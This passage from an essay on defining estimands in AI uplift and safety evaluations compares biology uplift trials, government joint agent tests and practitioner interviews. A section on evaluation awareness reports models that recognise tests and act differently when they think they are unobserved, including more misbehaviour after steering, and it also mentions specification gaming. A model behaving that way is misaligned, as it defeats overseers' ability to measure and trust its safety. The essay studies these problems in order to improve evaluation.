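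The correlations are also fragile. Dropping one or two possible outliers gave overall correlations between 0.44 and 0.86. The 95% interval for the looser copies (0.00 to 0.83) overlaps the interval for the closer ones (0.79 to 0.97).

Heyard, Held and colleagues (2023), in *Design Differences Explain Variation in Results Between Randomized Trials*, tried to identify which mismatches mattered. For the 29 pairs with usable hazard ratios, they measured the spread of the differences between trial and database results, on a scale where 1 is the spread expected from chance. The spread was 1.90. Adjusting for whether the database study copied its trial closely or loosely reduced it only to 1.72, but adjusting for three specific mismatches reduced it to 1.003, almost exactly what chance would produce. The three were treatment that started in hospital, maintenance drugs that patients had to stop,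 and drugs that took a long time to work. However, they chose these three by comparing 1,024 possible models on 29 data points, so the near-perfect fit may be partly due to luck.

A larger review supports the general pattern but not all of these details. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials*, collected 106 pairs from 49 studies, including 29 pairs from RCT-DUPLICATE. The correlation was 0.58 overall and 0.83 among the 62 closer copies. In this wider set, neither stopping maintenance drugs nor registering a protocol had a detectable link with agreement, and the best combination of design features explained only about 10% of the variation in the gaps. Some mismatches were obvious. For example, two studies used records from US military veterans, who were 98.8% male, to copy trials in which 66% of patients were men.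 Both got results that differed from the trials' results by more than chance would explain.

Researchers who copy a finished trial already know its result and could, even unintentionally, adjust their design to reach it. To rule this out, the RCT-DUPLICATE team also predicted the results of seven trials that were still running. Six had reported results by April 2026, according to *U.S. Food and Drug Administration Webinar on the RCT-DUPLICATE Initiative* (Wang and Schneeweiss, 2026). Four of the five closely copied trials agreed with the predictions to within chance, and the one loosely copied trial didn't. This is encouraging, but one of the four ended early, and its interval, 0.59 to 2.79, was so wide that almost any sensible prediction would have agreed with it. The closely copied trial that disagreed with its prediction compared two blood thinners. Its estimate was 0.44, and the database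 study's was 0.67.

Randomised trials with nearly identical designs can also disagree. A trial of the blood thinner rivaroxaban in patients with leg clots gave a hazard ratio of 0.68, which favours the drug. Another in patients with lung clots gave 1.12, which favours its comparator. The published intervals are so wide that a gap of this size would arise by chance about one time in ten. The corresponding database studies, which were more precise, gave 0.75 and 0.67.

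### Fifteen teams, five hypotheses

RCT-DUPLICATE started from detailed trial designs, whereas the teams in a psychology experiment, *Crowdsourcing hypothesis tests* (2020), shared only a hypothesis. Landy and colleagues asked 15 research teams to design their own studies of the same five questions about moral judgment, negotiation and unconscious attitudes, then randomly assigned more than 15,000 participants to different versions of the studies.

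For four of the five hypotheses, different teams' materials produced statistically significant effects in opposite directions. Even where the teams came closest to agreeing, their estimates ranged from −0.37 to +0.26 standard deviations. On a test with a standard deviation of 15 points, that range would run from a loss of 5.6 points to a gain of 3.9.

Participants drawn from the same pools were randomly assigned to versions, so differences between the teams' recruits can't explain why some effects were significant in opposite directions, and the materials must have mattered. The teams' skill at designing studies explained almost none of the variation. Each team had chosen its own treatment and outcome, and so had defined its own estimand, even though all 15 would have described their hypothesis in the same words.

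"AI helps novices plan experiments" is a hypothesis of this kind, because AI could help people write a protocol from scratch but mislead them when they look for errors in a finished one.

Landy and colleagues gave no team a full definition of the treatment and outcome, so their experiment measures how much results vary without one, but not how much a definition would have reduced that variation. If every team had used the same materials, their results would have differed only through sampling error, but the teams would have been repeating one study 15 times and would have learned nothing about whether the hypothesis holds for other materials.

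### Biology uplift results side by side

Published studies of AI uplift in biology differ in almost every attribute of the estimand. The table compares four studies that are often discussed together on this question: Active Site's laboratory trial, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (the computer-based study), and the planning studies by OpenAI and RAND.

| Attribute | Active Site | Computer-based study | OpenAI, 2024 | RAND, 2024 |
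|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI access | Mid-2025 chatbots, safeguards off | Several 2025 models, safeguards on | GPT-4, safeguards off for experts and on for students | Summer 2023 models, safeguards on |
| Comparator | Internet | Internet | Internet | Internet |
| Population | 153 novices | 57 novices | 50 biologists with PhDs, 50 students | 12 teams of three researchers |
| Time allowed | Eight weeks | Up to 13 hours for the longest tasks | Up to five hours | Seven weeks |
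| Outcome | Completing three laboratory tasks | Accuracy on test questions and coding tasks | Accuracy of written answers, out of 10 | Experts' rating of a written plan, from 1 to 9 |
| Summary | Difference in completion rates | Odds ratio | Difference in means | Difference in means |
| Result | −1.4 percentage points (−9.9 to 6.9) | 4.16 (2.63 to 6.87) | +0.88 for experts, +0.25 for students | −0.22 (about −1.2 to 0.8) |

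According to the computer-based study, Anthropic's own planning trials with novices for Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 found notable uplift on acquiring biological weapons, which contributed to Anthropic's decision to apply stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4. The same paper criticises earlier uplift studies for testing one model at a time, often with only eight to ten participants. Results from groups that small would vary widely even if every developer used the same estimand.

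The models improved considerably between 2023 and 2025, which could explain why RAND found no benefit and Anthropic later found a notable one. That improvement can't explain why Active Site's results differ from those of the computer-based study, because both used models from 2025. Safeguards can't explain the difference either, unless they made the models more helpful, because Active Site's participants gained less even with the safeguards off. In the computer-based study, 89.6% of participants with LLMs gave no sign of trouble with the safeguards.

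The choice of summary makes little difference. Expressed as an odds ratio, Active Site's primary result is 0.78, still far below 4.16.

The outcome is a more plausible explanation because answering a question about a procedure requires different skills from carrying it out. Active Site also required participants to complete three tasks, while the computer-based study averaged accuracy over many separate ones. Suppose AI raises the chance of completing each of three independent tasks from 40% to 50%. The chance of completing all three then rises from 6.4% to 12.5%, a gain of about 6 percentage points rather than 10.

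The participants and the way the researchers assigned them also differed. In the computer-based study, ten people from fields such as English and philosophy did the multiple-choice and written tasks, which made up six of the eight task sets. They alternated between working with and without LLMs in a fixed order to control for differences in ability. But they could carry what they had learned from an LLM into the next task without one, which would make the measured uplift too small. The other 47 people had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, and the researchers randomly assigned each of them to one condition for the coding and design tasks.

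The treatment also changed during the study. Claude Opus 4 came out halfway through, and the researchers made it available to reflect real conditions. Only 11% of participants used it, and the researchers found no significant effect on the results.

### One missing effect, several explanations

The exception in the computer-based study was a long-form virology task, where people with LLMs scored slightly lower than controls. The researchers think the comparator was responsible, because they gave both groups the published paper that described the method behind the task. Controls therefore didn't have to find the key source, and the task became interpreting a paper with or without an LLM's help. The models didn't receive the paper and had to find relevant literature themselves.

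This explanation is plausible. The same technically trained group did another task without such a paper, and people with LLMs averaged 0.778 while controls averaged 0.167, so the group's background alone can't explain the missing uplift. But the virology task had other problems, since the researchers accidentally left a required section out of the instructions and some models refused to answer. To isolate the paper's effect, they would have needed to assign it at random too, creating four groups with neither aid, only the paper, only LLMs, or both. They could then have compared the uplift from LLMs with and without the paper on the same task.

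The comparison between Active Site and the computer-based study has the same problem on a larger scale. At least five differences could contribute to the gap between their results: the tasks, how success was counted, the participants, the time allowed and the method of assignment. Some may widen the gap while others narrow it. If Active Site's participants had also taken the computer-based tests, with the same models and controls, the effect of changing the outcome would have been visible within a single trial.

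Two other comparisons in the computer-based study are easy to misread. On a molecular biology test, the best model working alone scored 0.492, while novices with LLMs averaged 0.253. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult questions from many subjects, novices with LLMs scored higher, at 0.278 compared with 0.211 for the best model alone. A model's benchmark score therefore can't substitute for measuring the effect of giving people access to it. Novices with LLMs also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and no LLMs, so this result doesn't show how they would have compared with more time or the same tools.

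Wang and Schneeweiss propose a way to use studies whose results are known to diverge. Researchers first copy a completed trial and measure the divergence between the two results. They then use the same data and methods to study a related question that no trial has answered, and check how the new result would change if the divergence were the same. The first study gives θ₁ + ξ₁, where θ₁ is the trial's effect and ξ₁ the divergence, and the second gives θ₂ + ξ₂. Subtracting ξ₁ from the second result recovers θ₂ only if ξ₁ and ξ₂ are about equal after an adjustment for precision, which Wang and Schneeweiss call an untestable assumption.

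A developer could try something similar with a cheap planning study and an expensive laboratory trial. Suppose the planning study finds an uplift of 25 percentage points for one model and the laboratory trial finds 5, a divergence of 20. If the planning study finds 30 points for the next model, the developer would subtract 20 and predict a laboratory uplift of 10. But if the new model can also watch a video of someone's work and point out mistakes, it might help more in the laboratory without improving written plans. The divergence would then shrink, and the prediction would underestimate the increase in danger.

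### Joint tests by government institutes

Government AI institutes have tried to bring their methods together through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Japan AISI lists reports from the network's second joint exercise, on evaluating language models in different languages, and its third, on AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks using tools.

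The third exercise, published in July 2025, covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. The Australian Department of Industry's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) reports that the United Kingdom, Singapore and Japan led the exercise, which aimed to build better, shared ways of testing agents. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* likewise describes participants from nine members working to align their approaches. Three members, including the EU's AI Office, ran the cybersecurity tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025).

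The institutes agreed on the kinds of risk to study and worked on methods together. This helps prepare for matching estimands, but it doesn't test whether matching brings results closer. The second and third exercises covered different subjects, so comparing their results can't show whether the institutes came to agree more. A stronger design would have each institute test the same system twice, first with its own definition of success and then with a shared one.

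Success is hard to define in these tests. Singapore AISI and Korea AISI (2026) ran a follow-up evaluation of agents that expose sensitive data during routine use, with no attacker involved. The third exercise had found that agents can struggle to protect such data, sometimes because they don't understand what is private or who will see it. The two institutes warn that automated and human evaluation may be inconsistent, because opinions differ about a task and its context.

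Suppose two institutes test the same agent on the same 100 office tasks. In 12 tasks, it sends a customer's bank details to a stranger. In another 18, it gives a manager an employee's home address when the manager asked only for a work address. If one institute counts only the first kind as a leak and the other counts both, they report rates of 12% and 30%. More testing won't remove this difference. The institutes would have to agree on who is entitled to see a home address, which may depend on the country.

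The Singapore and Korea evaluation also has a different target from a red-team success rate, so an agent could do well on one and badly on the other. Because the evaluation concerns leaks in ordinary use, the relevant distribution is what legitimate users ask an agent to do rather than what attackers want.

### An experiment on evaluation teams

None of the AI evaluations described so far randomly assigned teams either to use a shared, registered estimand or to define their own. Such an experiment would be the most direct test of whether pre-specification makes separate evaluations agree, but running it with ordinary uplift trials would be expensive.

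Suppose each team runs a trial with 100 people per group and a success rate of around 25%. Sampling error alone gives the teams' estimates a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points. If differences in the teams' estimands add variation with a standard deviation of 8 points, the total standard deviation is √(6² + 8²) = 10 points. A shared estimand could at best reduce it from 10 points to 6. With ten teams in each condition, the organisers would have only about a 40% chance of detecting even that reduction. With 20 in each, the chance would be about two in three, but the experiment would need 8,000 participants.

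Landy and colleagues' design is more practical. The organisers could ask teams to design uplift studies of the same question, give half the teams a complete estimand, and assign participants from one large pool to the resulting studies. Teams would not have to recruit anyone, and large samples for each study would reduce sampling error. Red-team evaluations would be easier still, because a team can run thousands of automated attacks on the same model. Half the teams could receive a full threat model, and the other half only a request to measure how easily the model can be jailbroken. The organisers would also need to check whether teams had followed the definition they were given, since most of the economists given a shared design did not follow it exactly.

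## Which disagreements does a shared estimand leave in place?

Even if every team in such an experiment followed its definition exactly, the teams could still disagree about what an AI system can do and whether a developer should release it. A more complete estimand would settle some of these disagreements, such as those that arise because the teams left out a detail such as how much time participants had. It wouldn't help when a team can define its target, such as how real attackers would perform, but its study has no data on it. It also wouldn't help when two teams agree on an effect and its size but disagree about whether an effect of that size is dangerous. Small samples, analysts' choices and judges' mistakes, described earlier, can also divide teams.

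### What practitioners say goes wrong

*RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 16 experts on uplift studies of language models, out of 53 approached in July and August 2025. Seven of the 16 studies they discussed aimed to assess worst-case misuse, and the researchers didn't expect to publish three of them because of security or commercial concerns. Only one interviewee worked for an AI company, despite several attempts to recruit more, and at least 14 worked at institutions in the United States. RAND released it in March 2026 as a working paper that may not have been formally peer reviewed. The interviews identify problems that practitioners notice, but don't measure how much each problem changes a study's result.

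Paskov and colleagues grouped the problems into ten challenges. Most of them involve the estimand, but a fuller definition would settle only some.

| Challenge | Would a fuller estimand settle it? |
|---|---|
| Choosing what the control group has | Yes, by naming the comparator |
| Models that change during the study | Yes, by naming the version |
| Participants who share AI answers, or controls who secretly use AI | Yes, by naming the unit of randomisation and a strategy for secret use |
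| Uneven skill with AI | Yes for today's users, but not for future ones |
| Participants' expectations of AI | Partly, by stating whether they belong to the treatment |
| Sparse documentation | Only if the team publishes the definition |
| Study questions that don't match the decision | Not if the decision depends on future performance |
| Recruiting the right people | Not if the right people are real attackers |
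| Comparing results over time and between models | Not without new data for each period or model |
| Tasks that cover only some routes to harm | No |

### Details that teams leave out

The interviewee from an AI company predicted that a complete novice who had never used generative AI would gain little from it, but might succeed at the same task after six months of practice. So two trials of the same model could report very different uplifts if one team recruited regular chatbot users and the other didn't. Both results could be right, and the apparent conflict would disappear once the teams stated how much experience their participants had with generative AI.

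Interviewees suggested several ways to handle differences in skill, which affect the estimand differently. Recruiting only people above a certain skill level changes the population. Giving everyone with AI access an introductory course changes the treatment. Balancing skill between the groups during randomisation changes neither, but makes the estimate more precise.

The computer-based biology study suggests that skill in using the models matters a good deal. On LAB-Bench, a set of biology questions, the best model working alone scored 0.605, while novices with access to several models averaged 0.422. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* concludes that participants weren't getting the most out of the models. Copying the best model's answers would have earned a novice a well-above-average score, although nobody could have known in advance which model was best. Participants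 who deferred more to the models also tended to do better. The study's uplift estimate therefore applies to people who use models as these participants did, and a team concerned about more skilful users has a different estimand.

The evidence from Active Site's laboratory trial is harder to interpret. Heavy users of the chatbots did no better than light users, and *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* suggests that using them well may take more prompting skill than participants had after four hours of training. But participants chose how much to use the chatbots, and those who were struggling may have asked the most questions. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single chatbot. If people learn laboratory work mainly by watching it, better prompting might not have helped much. A trial that randomly assigned people to short or long training would show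 how much the extra training helps.

Teams that test a model without human participants face a similar choice about elicitation, or how to draw out what the model can do. They can write better prompts, allow more attempts or build a better scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, a LessWrong critique of Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, gives an example in which the model, using an experimental scaffold, achieved a 427-fold speedup on a task whose threshold was 100-fold. If a developer defines the target as the model's performance with a standard scaffold, and an auditor defines it as the model's best performance with any scaffold, they could reach different verdicts from the same runs.

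The model's name may not be enough to identify it. One interviewee was planning a cybersecurity study when the model the team intended to use began refusing many more requests. Its name hadn't changed, but the team could no longer get the earlier version. Paskov and colleagues report a proposed solution, versioned snapshots, in which the developer keeps a fixed copy of the model available for the whole study and labels any change to its configuration. Researchers could use sensitive versions through a secure system, so the developer wouldn't have to release them publicly. Both the snapshots and the secure access depend on the developer's cooperation.

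Time limits are easy to report, but a shorter limit can make the measured uplift either smaller or larger. In the computer-based study, people with LLMs kept improving on most of the tests while controls' scores stayed largely the same, so a shorter limit would have produced a smaller uplift on those tests. If controls eventually catch up, as in the earlier example of a task that 80% of both groups finish within a week, a shorter limit produces a larger uplift.

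Participants also know whether they have an AI system, and their expectations of it may affect how they work. A team studying a product's release can count these expectations as part of the treatment, since customers will have expectations too. If a team wants only the model's technical contribution, it can say so in its estimand, but it will struggle to estimate that effect because it can't give the control group a placebo chatbot.

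### Targets that the study can't reach

Researchers who can't recruit attackers sometimes try to adjust a result from volunteers. They estimate the effect separately for different kinds of participant, then weight each effect by that group's share of the population they care about:

effect in the target population = sum of (effect in each group × that group's share of the target population)

Suppose AI access adds 4 percentage points for people without laboratory experience and 16 points for people with it. If 80% of the volunteers have no experience, the average uplift in the trial is 6.4 points. If 80% of attackers have experience, the weighted estimate for attackers is 13.6 points, more than twice the trial average.

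The adjustment works only if the groups capture every difference that changes the effect. Attackers may also be more patient than volunteers, more willing to take risks or more determined to get around a refusal. A trial can include experienced biologists and give their results more weight, but it can't do the same for people who want to cause mass casualties, because none take part. The proportion of attackers with laboratory experience is a guess.

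Future users present a similar difficulty. The interviewee who complained that safety studies conflate present performance with performance some years after launch was describing two estimands:

- present effect = E[Y(AI, today's skill)] − E[Y(no AI)]
- future effect = E[Y(AI, future skill)] − E[Y(no AI)]

A team can estimate the present effect with an ordinary trial. It can get closer to the future effect by training participants intensively, but it can't teach techniques that nobody has invented yet. The future effect may matter most for a release decision, especially if people can keep using the model for years.

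One interviewee proposed learning from staged releases. Companies often give a new product to some users before others. If the order depends on something unrelated to users' ability, such as server capacity, researchers can compare the two groups. This would show how the effect changes as ordinary users gain experience. But the results would arrive after the release had begun, and researchers would learn little about misuse if few of the early users were attackers.

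### Models that recognise a test

A model that behaves differently when it detects a test creates another gap between what a team can measure and what the team wants to know. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) defines evaluation awareness as a model's ability to tell an evaluation from ordinary use.

Suppose a model complies with 1% of harmful requests when it suspects a test and 6% when it doesn't, and that it suspects a test in 80% of test conversations and 20% of real ones.

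- Rate in the test: 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 6% = 2%
- Rate in real use: 0.2 × 1% + 0.8 × 6% = 5%

The team can define its target as the rate in real use, but its test estimates the 2%. Running more of the same tests would only make that estimate more precise.

Models can often distinguish tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) evaluated 12 models on 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, with questions such as whether each conversation seemed to serve a practical purpose. They scored the models by AUROC, which here is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of three companies did better than its predecessors.

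These scores depend on elicitation too. Choosing questions to suit each model, instead of asking every model the same ones, raised scores by up to 0.08, more than half the gap between the best and worst models. The real transcripts also came from public sources, which may not resemble any one company's traffic. Li and colleagues measured whether models can recognise a test when asked, so the scores don't show whether models consider the possibility unprompted or act on it.

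Some models do raise the possibility, unprompted, that they are being evaluated. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model stated this significantly more often than earlier models did. But silence doesn't show that a model is unaware. Anthropic says that Mythos 5's awareness of being evaluated is significant and "not always verbalized". *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026), a study of models that exploit loopholes in their tasks, found such statements extremely rare in its tests, but says it is likely that models are sometimes aware without revealing it.

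Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, compared what six open-weight models wrote with their internal activity. In all six, a simple classifier trained on that activity could separate test prompts from real ones, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers to an honesty test did not state any awareness of being tested. Across prompts, the classifier's scores correlated only weakly with what the models wrote (below 0.19). The models may recognise tests without mentioning them, or the classifier may be responding to differences in style between benchmark questions and ordinary chats.

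Awareness of being tested biases an estimate only if it changes what a model does. Researchers test this by steering, which means altering a model's internal activity while it responds. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* reports that when Anthropic steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 away from saying it was being tested, the model became more likely in some cases to misbehave in scenarios designed to tempt it. Bharadwaj describes work by the AI company Goodfire and UK AISI, which found that newer open-weight models more often mention that they are being tested, and that this makes them look safer than they are.

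The bias can also be in the opposite direction. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), in *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models*, note that a model may comply more readily with a harmful request if it thinks the request has no real consequences. The kind of test the model suspects also matters. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* found that one open model, Qwen3-32B, complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning described a request as a test of its abilities than when it described the request as a test of its limits. A team therefore can't assume that a test result is a lower or upper bound on how often a model will misbehave in real use.

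Researchers could try to estimate the missing rate by steering a model to behave as if nobody were testing it, but steering can damage other abilities. Heidari and colleagues found that Qwen3-32B returned empty answers at some settings. Researchers also need to decide which kind of evaluation awareness to suppress. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, argues that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead readers unless the claims specify the kind of awareness involved.

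Heidari and colleagues describe an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated* names the evaluator as Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and criticises Anthropic for treating the episode as a footnote.

OpenAI acknowledges in its system card for GPT-6 Astra that evaluation awareness limits what its alignment tests can show. It also monitors Astra for misaligned behaviour whenever the model uses tools for outside users. Only after release can this monitoring provide evidence about behaviour in real use, which the tests were meant to predict. The monitors may also miss some misaligned behaviour, since OpenAI reports that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol.

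### Questions outside the estimand

A team can define its outcome perfectly and still choose a task that has little to do with the danger. The interviewee planning the cybersecurity study worried about whether its simulated networks were realistic enough, and asked of an unrealistic one, "who cares about the uplift that's given?" This is a question of construct validity, meaning whether a measure captures what it is supposed to stand for, and defining a poor task in more detail does not make it more valid.

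Another interviewee pointed out that researchers have to restrict a misuse scenario to a few routes to study it. If AI access doesn't help people along one route to a weapon, it might still help them along another. A team could define its estimand as the effect across all routes, but it would first need a list of them, and experts may disagree about what belongs on it.

Agreement between evaluators doesn't guarantee validity. *Construct Validity of Claude Opus 4.8's System Card*, a commentary on LessWrong, objects that the evaluators in that card are largely from the same model family as the model under test. If the evaluators share the tested model's assumptions about what counts as safe behaviour, they could all agree on a wrong answer.

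Then someone has to decide what size of effect calls for action. OpenAI's 2024 study had no such threshold, which left room for the dispute described earlier. Anthropic did have one for the speedup task, but that did not settle how much weight the threshold should carry. Opus 4.6 exceeded it fourfold. According to *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, Anthropic then based its judgement about the model's autonomy mainly on an internal survey of 16 people and on qualitative impressions. The critique objects that Anthropic offers no plan for what to do when expert judgement is the last safeguard. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought Anthropic was right to release the model under the safeguards it chose, but argued that its process was breaking down.

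A harder choice is how to weigh a rare disaster against an average benefit. Paskov and colleagues note that policy decisions often depend on rare or hostile behaviour, while trials usually estimate averages. A different estimand can partly help. Suppose one model raises everyone's chance of success from 1% to 2%, while another makes success certain for one person in 100, who would otherwise have failed, and has no effect on anyone else. Both raise the average by 1 percentage point. A team could tell the two models apart by estimating the effect separately for the most capable participants, if it knew who they were and could recruit enough of them.

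Small trials provide little information about rare successes. If none of 100 people with AI access completes a task, the true success rate could still be as high as 3%, or 30 successes among 1,000 people who tried. Even with a shared definition of the effect and the exact success rate, a developer would still have to decide how much benefit to scientists and students could justify a small chance of an epidemic.

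It also matters who decides, because a developer that picks the task, sets the threshold and interprets the result has a commercial interest in all three, while other people bear much of the risk. One interviewee suggested consulting domain experts, study designers and decision-makers before a trial about how well its task represents the real danger. They could also register in advance what real-world outcomes they would expect from different results. This would stop anyone from adjusting the interpretation afterwards, but somebody would still have to choose whom to consult and whose opinion prevails.

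### One estimate, opposite advice

Two teams can agree on a trial's estimand and results and still give opposite advice. In an invented trial with 200 people per group, 18 people with AI access complete a laboratory task that stands in for one stage of making a weapon, compared with 12 controls. The uplift is 3 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.2 to 8.2. Both teams accept the estimand, the estimate and the interval. They also agree that the developer should delay release if the model would cause more than 0.01 extra attacks a year, or one per century.

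| | Team that advises release | Team that advises delay |
|---|---|---|
| Uplift in the task | 3 points | 3 points |
| People who would attempt it each year | 10 | 50 |
| Chance that completing it leads to an attack | 1% | 10% |
| Expected extra attacks per year | 0.003 | 0.15 |
| Compared with the limit of 0.01 | Below | Above |

Each team multiplies the first three rows together. One expects an extra attack about every 330 years, and the other expects one about every seven years.

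A larger trial would not resolve their disagreement. If it confirmed an uplift of exactly 3 points, each would give the same advice as before. If the true uplift were 8.2 points, at the top of the interval, the expected numbers would rise to 0.008 and 0.41, still on opposite sides of the limit.

The teams could make "extra attacks per year" their estimand, since that is their real concern. But the trial has no data on how many people would attempt the task or how often completing it would lead to an attack, so they would need intelligence about attackers and studies of the later stages. Even if new evidence persuaded both teams that 0.003 was correct, an official who would accept only one extra attack per thousand years would still advise delay.

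### What naming the target achieves

Advocates of estimands can reply that a precise definition exposes these gaps. The invented example supports them. Had the teams argued only about whether the uplift was "meaningful", they might have run another trial. Because they wrote down what they wanted to know, they could see that they already had what they needed from the trial and that their dispute was about attackers and the later stages.

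Exposing a disagreement doesn't always resolve it. If two teams discover that one allowed a day and the other a week, they can immediately explain why their results differ, though each may still prefer its own time limit. If they disagree about how skilful users will be in three years, they know what evidence is missing but can't collect it yet. If they disagree about how much risk is acceptable, they need someone with the authority to decide. With a clear definition of the estimand, they can tell which of these situations they are in. Readers may also ignore the definition, as they did when they circulated METR's 18% figure as a productivity boost.

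The solutions that practitioners proposed have similar limits. One is for organisations to build shared libraries of tasks, which would spread the cost and let several teams measure the same outcome. This would remove many accidental differences between studies. But Paskov and colleagues warn that researchers might settle on tasks that are easy to measure rather than ones that matter, in which case every team could report the same uplift on a task that no attacker would need to perform.

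Paskov and colleagues also recommend that policymakers rely on several studies with different designs, because no single design is strong in every respect. This is in tension with standardisation, since studies with different designs usually have different estimands, which makes their results harder to compare. A consortium could get some of the benefits of both approaches by asking each team to run one task from the shared library and one of its own choosing. Results on the shared task would show whether the teams agree when they measure the same thing, and results on the other tasks would show whether the finding holds more widely.
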